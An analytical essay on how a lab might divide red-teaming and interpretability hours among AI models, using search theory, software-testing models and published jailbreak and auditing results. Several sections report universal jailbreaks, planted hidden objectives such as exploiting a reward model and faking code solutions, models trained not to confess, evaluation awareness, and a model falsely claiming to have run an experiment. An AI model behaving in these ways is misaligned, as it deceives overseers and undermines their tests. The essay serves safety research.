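The mathematician Bernard Koopman solved this problem during the Second World War, when the US Navy had few aircraft to search large areas of ocean for submarines and downed pilots. He worked out how to divide the flying time, at first in a confidential report. *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) set out a revised treatment that he had presented to operations researchers in 1953.

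The searcher divides the sea into cells and gives each a probability of containing the object. That probability corresponds to baseline risk, and flying time corresponds to testing hours. Residual risk corresponds to the probability that the object is in a cell and still undetected.

Braga's 1974 thesis, *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives the exponential formula from the way a search aircraft moves. Suppose the aircraft flies short legs in random directions. Each new leg has a fixed chance of passing over the object, but it adds to the probability of success only if earlier legs missed the object. The formula follows because the gain from the next leg is proportional to the probability that the object is still undetected.

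A pilot who flew perfectly parallel lines would never cover the same water twice, and the probability would rise linearly until the whole cell was covered. Braga treats random and perfectly parallel searches as the two extremes, places real searches somewhere between them, and considers the random formula the cautious choice. Testing teams can differ in the same way. Red-teamers who keep no shared record of what they have tried will repeat many of their attempts, while a team that works through a list of attacks will avoid repetition at least until the list runs out.

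Braga's worked example has two hours of searching and four cells. The cells have the same size and response rate, and their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Division of the two hours | Probability of finding the object |
|---|---|
| All in the likeliest cell | 0.346 |
| Equal time in all four cells | 0.394 |
| Time in proportion to probability | 0.440 |
| Best division | 0.455 |

The best division spends 60, 42, 18 and 0 minutes on the four cells. Braga admits that leaving out a cell in a similar plan "does not seem very wise at a first sight", but the other three are still more likely to hold the object when time runs out. The best division improves on equal time by about 16 per cent and on proportional time by only 3 per cent. In a case like this, a lab that divided its hours in proportion to its estimates of baseline risk would already have most of the benefit.

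The searcher divides the hours best by starting in the most likely cell, staying until its remaining probability falls to that of the next most likely cell, then working on both together, and so on. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) describes the result as a "plateau of equal density", which becomes wider and lower with each further hour. An egalitarian would lower the highest remaining probability, and here doing so also gives the greatest chance of success, which is another instance of Mill's observation.

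The Coast Guard's paper includes a theorem that splitting a search into several smaller ones achieves as much as a single large search, provided that each is the best possible given what the earlier ones covered. A lab that gets its testing hours in instalments therefore loses nothing if it updates its estimates of residual risk each time. Moulin states that when returns diminish, a larger budget never reduces any recipient's share under either rule, so a lab that gets more hours never has reason to regret those it has already spent on a model.

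How much a lab would gain from the best division depends on what it does now. The U.S. Coast Guard compared the best plan for a first search with a method that search planners had used for about fifty years, which fixed the size of the search area regardless of how much flying time they had. At the amount of effort for which the old method was apparently designed, the two had practically the same chance of success, 51 per cent. At roughly four times that effort, the old method had a 65 per cent chance and the best plan 89 per cent. At about a fifth of it, the chances were 13 and 17 per cent. These figures were calculated for an idealised search, but they suggest that a fixed formula for dividing testing hours may work well until the testing budget changes.

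The best plan also depends on how returns diminish. In another of the Coast Guard's examples, the target has an even chance of being in a small central block, and the searcher has enough time to cover half the whole area once. With perfect parallel sweeps, concentrating on the centre and its surroundings succeeds 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for spreading the search thinly over the whole area. With random search, the thin search does slightly better, by 39 per cent to 38. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) judged the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military uses but found "definite drawbacks" elsewhere, and extended Koopman's theory beyond that assumption.

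Later work also covers unequal response rates. Iida (1984) gives each cell its own exponential rate and adds a location-dependent reward for finding the object. Multiplying the reward by the cell's probability gives the equivalent of baseline risk, so a rare but disastrous failure can outweigh a common, trivial one.

Search theorists' warnings about estimates also apply here. A search plan is best only relative to the planner's own probabilities. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, proves that under mild conditions such a plan does not maximise the true probability of detection at every moment. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) shows that the true probability still approaches one in the limit, but a lab short of hours is not near that limit.

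Suppose the estimate of B's baseline is 20 when the true value is 100, the same as A's, and both models have a response rate of 0.02. An allocation based on that estimate gives A 90 of the 100 hours and leaves a total residual risk of 98.7. An equal split, which needs no estimates, would have left 73.6.

### The same problem in testing software modules

Software engineers reached the same formula by studying how a manager should divide testers' time among the modules of a large program, which different people write and test separately. The standard tools are reliability growth models, which describe how the number of undiscovered faults falls as testing continues. A common model assumes that the number of faults found with a little more effort is proportional to the number that remain. This is the same assumption as before, applied to faults instead of risk.

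Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development*, solve the problem for ten modules with different numbers of faults and different detection rates. They also give each module a weight for how much its faults matter. In their main example, 50,000 hours of work reduce the expected number of faults from 514 to 172. (The paper calls this a reduction of 33.6 per cent, but that is roughly the share that remains. The reduction is about two thirds.)

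Their more useful finding for a lab is that moderate errors in the estimates cause proportionally smaller errors in the allocation. When they raised the estimated number of faults in one module by 40 per cent, its best allocation rose by only 12 per cent, from 6,254 hours to 7,011. When they lowered the estimate by 30 per cent, the allocation fell by 13 per cent. With exponential returns, errors shrink because the formula for h_i uses the logarithm of the baseline, whereas in the earlier square-root example they grew. An error as large as the fivefold one in B's baseline still distorts the split considerably.

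Huang and Lyu assume that programmers repair every fault at once and introduce no new ones. This is optimistic for jailbreaks, since a repair may take weeks and may block only the wording the tester used. A lab using the formula should set k by the risk that repairs remove, not by the rate at which testers report problems.

The best evidence for the gain over simpler rules is a set of calculations by Hou, Kuo and Chang in *Efficient Allocation of Testing Resources for Software Module Testing*. Their example has 20,000 hours of testing to divide among five modules, which contain 200 faults in total.

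| Division of the hours | Faults remaining |
|---|---|
| Equal | 128 |
| In proportion to remaining faults | 125 |
| Best division | 115 |

The best division removes 85 faults, 18 per cent more than the 72 removed with equal hours. Its advantage looks larger when measured in hours, because it gets down to 120 faults in 14,700 hours, while neither of the simpler rules gets that far in 20,000. All the inputs are assumed, so the example only illustrates what a manager could gain.

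Hou and colleagues also varied the testers' skill, meaning the largest share of faults they could detect however long they worked. The best division of hours left 99 per cent as many faults as an equal division when that share was 0.1 in every module, and 59 per cent as many when it was 0.9. If testers can find only a small share of any model's faults, a lab gains little from optimising how it divides their hours and should probably work on better methods instead.

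The formula r·exp(−k·h) leaves out this limit on what testers can detect, so it implies that enough hours remove nearly all the risk. In the five-module example, testers could never find more than 3 per cent of the faults in one module and 0.3 per cent in another. The best division gave 280 hours to the first module and none to the second, although together they had 65 of the 200 faults.

Such a limit would considerably change the result for the slow model. In the earlier example, A and B each have a baseline of 100, their response rates are 0.04 and 0.01, and they share 200 hours. If testers can reach only 30 of B's 100 points, because the other 70 come from weaknesses that none of their methods will reveal, the utilitarian rule gives A 92 hours and B 108, leaving residual risks of 2.5 for A and 80.2 for B. B's share overtakes A's only at a total of about 173 hours, compared with 92 without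 the limit.

The egalitarian rule equalizes risk at 74.4 points per model by giving B 193 hours and leaving A almost untested. Total risk is 149 points, much worse than the 83 under the utilitarian rule. This is a new form of Arrow's objection, since nearly all the hours go to a model they can barely help.

The lab could not tell from early results that this was happening, because a model that responds slowly to testing and a model whose faults are mostly out of reach both yield little in the first few hours. More hours will eventually make the slow model safe, but the other needs a new method of testing, or safeguards that work even if nobody finds the faults.

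## Estimating what an hour of red-teaming buys

To use the formula r·exp(−k·h), a lab needs a value for the response rate k, but red-team records rarely contain one. At best they list the weaknesses testers found and the hours spent finding them. An hour of red-teaming can reveal a weakness, give evidence about how safe the model is and, once an engineer has fixed the weakness, remove some risk. A lab can get a lot of one of these benefits and almost none of the others.

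### Why many findings can mean little risk removed

In July 2026, before releasing its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 chip-hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the best attack found succeeded on 10 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test, and on none after engineers added more safeguards.

That result measures the effect of the fix on one attack, and real attackers can use others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the system after each one. AISI's testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback from the classifiers. They found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours, and AISI expects further testing to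 find similar ones.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters most for weak models. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, and has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. If a strong model has two weaknesses, the attacker succeeds 19 per cent of the time, and fixing one cuts this to 10 per cent. If a weak model has 40, the attacker succeeds 98.5 per cent of the time, and fixing ten cuts this to 95.8 per cent. Ten findings on the weak model therefore reduce risk by less than 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for a single finding on the strong model.

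The last ten fixes on the weak model would remove 65 points. Returns therefore increase as the work proceeds, whereas the exponential formula assumes they diminish, although the last weaknesses are also likely to be the hardest to find. A lab that can't expect to fix most of the 40 weaknesses would do better to build a new safeguard that closes many of them at once. A few findings may still help it decide what to build, which is how OpenAI used its automated search.

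Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the extreme case. The developer cannot fix copies that other people are already running, so finding a weakness after release does not reduce the risk from those copies.

### How long experts take to break a model

The best-known timings come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to find one in the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than 7 hours in the second, which required a new attack. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

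Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the AISI team, gave similar figures for other comparisons.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Provider, among recent models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Kind of request, on the same model | about 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |

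Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and the statistics support this. If breaking times vary as widely as the exponential formula implies, a single result of seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from 2 to more than 270 hours. Two equally robust systems would show at least a fortyfold gap about one time in 20. AISI's account of the attacks is better evidence of progress than the ratio, because a system that yields to a public attack is easier to break than one that requires a new attack.

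A lab can't predict these times from how capable a model is. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them. A more capable model may well have a higher baseline risk, but a lab has to measure its robustness separately.

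AISI's results from 2026 are harder to compare. The Decoder reported that AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. On Claude Fable 5, AISI's testers needed a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions and about two more days to get some steps of longer tasks. By the time the model launched, they had not reliably gotten it to complete a long task. AISI warned that these times did not measure how robust Fable 5 was relative to other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

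### Funding a model or a model and a domain

In Davies's figures, the thirtyfold gap between kinds of request on one model is wider than the tenfold gap between providers. One kind of request took five hours and another took ten minutes, so their average of a little over two and a half hours describes neither. Times vary by kind of request because companies build some safeguards for particular dangers. A request about a pathogen may have to get past a monitoring system that doesn't check for fraud.

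The harm at stake also differs between domains, so baseline risk and response rate each depend on both the model and the domain. A lab should therefore usually allocate hours to model-domain pairs, such as Fable 5.2 on biology or Opus 4.8 on hacking. The same formulas apply, with each pair as a recipient.

However, a lab with 15 models and five domains has 75 model-domain pairs, and 1,500 hours would allow only 20 hours for each, too few to estimate a response rate for most. It makes sense to split a model by domain only where the safeguards or the possible harm differ greatly, and to pool the rest. Even the estimate for a single pair is an average across different requests. AISI found that coverage could be uneven within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

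### What a clean test proves

When testers find nothing, the hour has bought only evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much. Take two hypotheses about a model. If it is unsafe, it gives a harmful answer to a share p_u of test prompts, and if it is acceptable, to a smaller share p_s. If testers try n independent prompts and get no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

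Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The lab's new odds that the model is unsafe are its earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A value of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a value near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed budget. For a set of prompts, the most reassuring result is a clean one, so the ceiling on evidence of safety is Λ for a clean result at the largest n the budget allows.

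Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the same number as in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table assumes that the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate and that the lab initially considers the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable.

| Harm rate if unsafe | Λ after 520 clean prompts | Chance that the model is unsafe | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
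| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

The same clean result is strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. It shows with 95 per cent confidence that the harm rate is at most 0.57 per cent, or one prompt in 174. That limit would offer little reassurance if the harm were help with a biological weapon.

Running more prompts is an inefficient way to solve the problem. Kaur's alternative is a procedure that separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. p_u and p_s then become the chances that a whole red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If these are 90 and 10 per cent, a single failed campaign gives a Λ of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same Λ at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the chances are 90 and 85 per cent,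 five failed campaigns in a row give a Λ of only 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a high success rate alone doesn't make a test informative.

Making a campaign longer can reduce its value as evidence. Extra hours raise the chance of breaking an unsafe model, but a good team with unlimited time may break an acceptable one too. By the end of 2025, AISI had broken every system it tested, so success could not distinguish between systems, although the time it took could. A lab could therefore set a time limit within which its testers usually break weak models but seldom break strong ones.

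Kaur adds two conditions that matter for counting hours. First, trials must be independent. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again without shared notes. Second, the lab needs a positive control, a model known to be unsafe, to measure how often the procedure succeeds. If the target behaves differently when it detects a test, the control will make the procedure look more informative than it is.

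### The hours behind Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that red-teaming of the model's safeguards took "thousands of hours in total". The most precise published figure is for the bug bounty, which Anthropic said at launch had involved over 1,000 hours. The system card shows that those hours were spent mainly on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A smaller private contest covered Fable 5 itself. The table lists these alongside the other efforts with published times or counts.

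| Target | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Public bounty | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | no universal jailbreak, two successes on single tasks |
| Fable 5 | Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | no success |
| Fable 5 | AISI | a few hours, then about two days | partial success |
| Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Trajectory Labs | five days adapting one method, about five on another | some single tasks, no universal jailbreak |
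| Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | 10a Labs | about 20 hours | no success |

The public bounty yielded two successes, or one per 500 hours, both on simpler tasks. At the same submission rate, the private contest's 2,000 submissions would amount to about 20 hours. Anthropic notes that participants couldn't rewind a conversation after a block or run highly automated attacks, so a determined attacker would have more options.

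By Kaur's standard, the bounty's hours are hard to assess, because Anthropic does not report how often the same participants would have broken a model known to be weak. It does give that comparison for its automated attacker, which completed 73 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7, 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards and 5 per cent on Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 could usually do, so a failure probably meant that the safeguards had worked. This is good evidence that Fable 5 is better defended than the other two against that attacker. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5 is better defended against human experts, who may think of attacks that the automated attacker does not.

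Reports of bypasses followed soon after the launch on June 9, 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered one hacker's claim, which Anthropic rejected. A report by Amazon researchers had larger consequences. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on June 26, and made Fable 5 generally available again on July 1.

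In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but anyone with access to the weaker models and the report could check it. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. A lab should subtract that kind of drawback from the benefit of a fix.

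Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks by severity. The draft criteria are how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A lab could use such scores to weight its findings before comparing hours across models. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the successor, Fable 5.1.

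### Whether returns diminish

Repeating the same request gives diminishing returns. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The first 69 tries bring the chance to 50 per cent, and the next 69 add only 25 percentage points. This curve follows the exponential formula, with tries in place of hours.

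But requests differ in difficulty, which makes the curve flatten sooner. If half of a set of harmful requests succeed on 10 per cent of tries and the other half on 0.1 per cent, ten tries at each request would break about 33 per cent of the set. Fifty tries would break about 52 per cent, and 500 tries only about 70 per cent. A lab that estimated k from the first ten tries would badly overestimate what later tries achieve.

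Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta. They used 160 requests without any special attack and sampled 50 answers to each, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 specialised attack methods on the same model, although the two studies used different judges. A computer can do this repetition at little expense, so when a lab estimates what an expert's hour adds, it should count only what the expert finds after the automated attempts have run.

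Expert work may not follow the same curve, because experts learn. AISI's two days of progress on Fable 5 built on what it had found in the first few hours. OpenAI prefers outside testers who have worked on several launches, since they already know its safeguards. Learning would make early hours on an unfamiliar model less productive than later ones, at least until the team runs out of ideas. Most published figures are totals for a whole campaign, so they can't show when that happens. If testers log the time of each success and engineers log how much risk each repair removed, a lab can find out from its own records.

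Some findings also remain useful after the campaign ends. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models, and did so for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. An hour spent on one model can therefore save time on its successors, a benefit that a calculation for a single model would leave out.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

To find out where its hours achieve most, a lab would naturally look at the attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which testers got what they asked for. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its own quantity accurately.

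Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one study of Llama 2, a new attack method scored 89 per cent and an established one 31 per cent. But the new method's score was based on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the established method's was based on a single answer. The number of tries may therefore explain more of the gap than the method does. The same problem would arise if a lab gave testers an afternoon on one model and a week on another.

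The second condition fails when the requests are poorly chosen or the judge makes mistakes. One widely used set of "harmful" requests included a question about tips for adult dating apps, which a safe model could reasonably answer. Judges, often AI models themselves, can also make different mistakes on different models. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) · α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) · (1 − α)

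Suppose two models each have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent, and a judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first model, the judge catches 76 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16 per cent of the failed ones, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. On the second, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly counts 30 per cent, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. A lab would conclude that the second model was less safe and might move hours to it, although the models are equally easy to break. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so the lab needs people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each model.

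Comparisons within one lab are more reliable when the requests, number of tries and judge stay the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for the GPT-5.6 model Sol. The share not refused fell from 41 per cent to 8.5, but this doesn't show that an expert hour on Astra achieves only a fifth as much as one on Sol. If the remaining jailbreaks are few and serious, finding and fixing one of them could remove more risk than several repairs to Sol.

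## Estimating what an hour of interpretability work buys

A red-teamer can start attacking a new model on the day it arrives. Interpretability researchers may first have to build or train a tool for that model, so their early hours can yield less than their later ones. The utilitarian splits so far are based on the opposite assumption, that returns diminish from the start. Interpretability work can also benefit more models than red-teaming, because one method, or one finding about weights that two products share, may reduce the risk from several models at once.

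### What a tool costs before it finds anything

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in a text, and writes a short description of it. The second gets only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second succeed.

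When the researchers went straight to this training, the first copy wrote nonsense, so they began by training both copies on summaries that another model had written. After that step, the second copy could account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent, with each doubling adding roughly the same amount. Returns on building the tool therefore rise at first, as the output goes from useless to readable, and then diminish.

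Much of this cost is computing time, but experts still have to make choices and check the results. In one experiment, a tool that read a layer just before the model's midpoint detected the cause of a planted flaw, while tools that read a layer two thirds of the way through did not. A good reconstruction score also doesn't prove that the tool works. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes one such tool whose training started from entirely implausible statements. The tool reconstructed activations nearly as well as a properly started one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Even sound versions invent details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across a passage and then confirm them with slower methods.

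The same team built separate tools for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using the same training data for all three. A lab that has done this once needs a new training run for its next model but can reuse the method.

### Moulin's example of rising returns

An example from Moulin shows how rising returns affect the two rules. In this version, adapted to testing, each of Moulin's units stands for a block of ten hours. Researchers already have tools for model A, and each block there removes 2 points of risk. On model B they have to build a tool, so each of the first ten blocks removes only 1 point, and each later block removes 4. If B gets y blocks, the benefit on B is y points up to ten blocks and 4y − 30 beyond that.

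| Total hours | Utilitarian hours on A, B | Points removed | Egalitarian hours on A, B | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100, 0 | 20 | 33, 67 | 13.3 |
| 140 | 140, 0 | 28 | 47, 93 | 18.7 |
| 160 | 0, 160 | 34 | 57, 103 | 22.7 |
| 200 | 0, 200 | 50 | 83, 117 | 33.3 |

The utilitarian rule gives every hour to A if the budget is below 150 hours and to B if it is above 150. At exactly 150 hours, giving all the hours to either model removes 30 points, and any split removes fewer. Under the egalitarian rule, which here equalizes the points removed, both models' hours grow steadily with the budget. B gets two of every three added hours until its tool is ready, and A gets two of every three after that.

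A small change in the list of models can have the same effect as a change in the budget. Moulin adds a third model, which yields 4 points per block for five blocks and nothing afterwards. With 180 hours, the utilitarian rule gives this third model 50 hours, A 130 and B none. If the lab then retires the third model, all 180 hours go to B, and A loses its whole share even though A and B now have 50 more hours to divide between them.

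Suppose a lab's budget alternates between 140 and 160 hours from one quarter to the next. If B changes so much each quarter that researchers have to rebuild its tool, a utilitarian lab would move its entire team between A and B every quarter. In practice the moves would take time, and at 160 hours B yields only 34 points to A's 32, so a lab near such a threshold loses little by keeping its team where it is.

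If the tool lasts, the lab risks never building it. With 140 hours every quarter, a manager who maximizes each quarter's total always chooses A, and removes 112 points over the year. Working only on B would remove 26 points in the first quarter and 56 in each of the next three, for a total of 194. That is 2 fewer points than A in the first quarter but 82 more over the year. Planning one instalment at a time lost nothing in the search problem, but that result depends on diminishing returns. When returns rise, the lab has to compare whole programmes over the life of the tool, because the marginal return on the next hour will always be higher for A.

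### Set-up costs when risk can run out

In Moulin's example, researchers can remove 4 points per block indefinitely, but a real model has a finite amount of risk. We can instead add a set-up period to the exponential formula. Suppose A and B both have a baseline risk of 100, and A has a response rate of 0.02. Researchers spend their first 40 hours on B building a tool, which removes no risk, and B's response rate after that is 0.04.

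The utilitarian allocation still jumps, though less sharply. With a budget of up to about 72 hours, A gets everything. Just above 72, A's share drops to about 10 hours and B gets 62, of which 40 go to the tool. Both shares then grow with the budget, reaching 62 hours for A and 88 for B when the budget is 150.

The egalitarian rule now does worse than in Moulin's example, because the early hours on B achieve nothing. Under Moulin's definition, the first 40 hours all go to B, since any time on A would put A ahead. A lab with only 30 hours would end the quarter with an unfinished tool and all 200 points of risk remaining. Spending those 30 hours on A would have reduced the risk to 155 points. An egalitarian lab should therefore check that it has enough hours to finish a tool before starting one.

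### Adding up the benefits to several models

Suppose an hour of red-teaming, spent on one model, removes 3 points of risk from A, 2.5 from B or 2 from C. An hour spent improving an interpretability method that all three models share removes 1.5 points from A, 1.2 from B and 0.8 from C. The hour of interpretability work removes 3.5 points in total, more than the 3 points from red-teaming A, although red-teaming is the better use of the hour for each model taken alone.

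A utilitarian lab should therefore continue the shared work until

(points the next hour removes from A) + (from B) + (from C) = λ

where λ is the marginal return on hours that serve a single model, here 3. If each model's team controls its own budget, none of them will pay for the shared work, since each sees only its own part of the benefit. Somebody who answers for all the models has to fund it.

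The shared hour is worth much less under the egalitarian rule. If C is the worst-placed model, only the 0.8 points that the hour removes from C count, not the 2.7 it removes from A and B. An hour of red-teaming C removes 2 points, so it is the better choice under this rule.

All this assumes that the method works on every model. If researchers have tried it only on A, and there is a chance q that it carries over to both B and C, the expected benefit is 1.5 + 2q, which exceeds 3 only if q is above 0.75. For a finding about what a set of weights represents, q can be close to 1 between products that share those weights, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For a method, q depends on how models differ. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens as a better way to read the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The lens can directly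 replace an earlier one in the same workflow, but a lab still has to fit it to each model's own activations.

### Looking for planted flaws

The best experiments on what interpretability adds are auditing games, in which researchers train a flaw into a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four human teams audit a model that secretly exploited known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of the four found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to estimate the value of an hour of interpretability work, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer.

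Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided both problems by using an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or through example conversations, and used two methods of training the model not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most trials had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 trials for each combination of model and tool.

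The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of trials with chat alone. The results for white-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Flaw planted through | Training against confession | Average effect of five white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | weaker | almost none, about 34% either way |
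| Documents | stronger | down 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | stronger | down 3.8 percentage points |

Averaged over all four groups, the gains and losses roughly cancel. Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did much better when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them. The best of these succeeded in 58 per cent of trials. For flaws of this kind, a lab should probably fund testing with a wide range of automated prompts before it funds work on the model's internals.

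Some large gains don't show in the averages. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when a user raised specific legislation. On one version, the auditor found it in 1 trial of 16 with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. At a success rate of 1 in 16, about 32 independent chat-only trials would have the same chance of finding the flaw as one trial with the oracle, and they would produce 320 guesses to check. But two black-box tools did slightly better than the oracle, with 15 successes each, and on another behaviour no white-box tool helped.

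White-box tools sometimes revealed a clue that the auditor failed to use. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. As in red-teaming, the yield depends partly on the investigator. The auditor was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger investigator, human or AI, might have got more from the same evidence.

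Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more favourable result for the natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that Sheshadri and colleagues did not test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 examine a version of the flawed model from the 2025 game. With the new tool, the auditor could trace the misbehaviour to its root cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not help. However, the new tool did not significantly increase the number of separate quirks the auditor found, and it added nothing when the auditor could search just the part of the training data that contained the cause. A lab has its own training data, so it should count only what interpretability finds beyond such a search.

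Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which could make their models easier to audit than models with accidental faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also describes it as unclear whether benefits measured this way carry over to naturally occurring behaviour. A lab can use the games to decide which tools to try, but not to set its response rates.

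### What interpretability added to real safety reports

An hour of interpretability work occasionally leads directly to a fix. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered. This led researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Correcting such examples can fix the fault at its source and benefit every later model trained on the data.

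More often, the work produces evidence. For the system card of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used the tool to read transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, looking for places where the model's internal activity differed from its words. In one transcript, the model falsely claimed to have run a simulation, and the tool's description of its activity at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". People reviewed the findings, which fell into ten patterns, and Anthropic judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so applying this conclusion to the released version assumes that little relevant had changed.

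Interpretability can also help a lab judge how far to trust its other tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 for signs that the model internally represented the situation as a test. In ten of them, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed such signs, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic tended to reduce the signs, which gives evaluators a way to improve tests they will reuse on other models.

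According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic had found by November that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Such an estimate matters for dividing hours because a lab can't correct a baseline risk estimate without knowing in which direction, and by how much, the tests were wrong.

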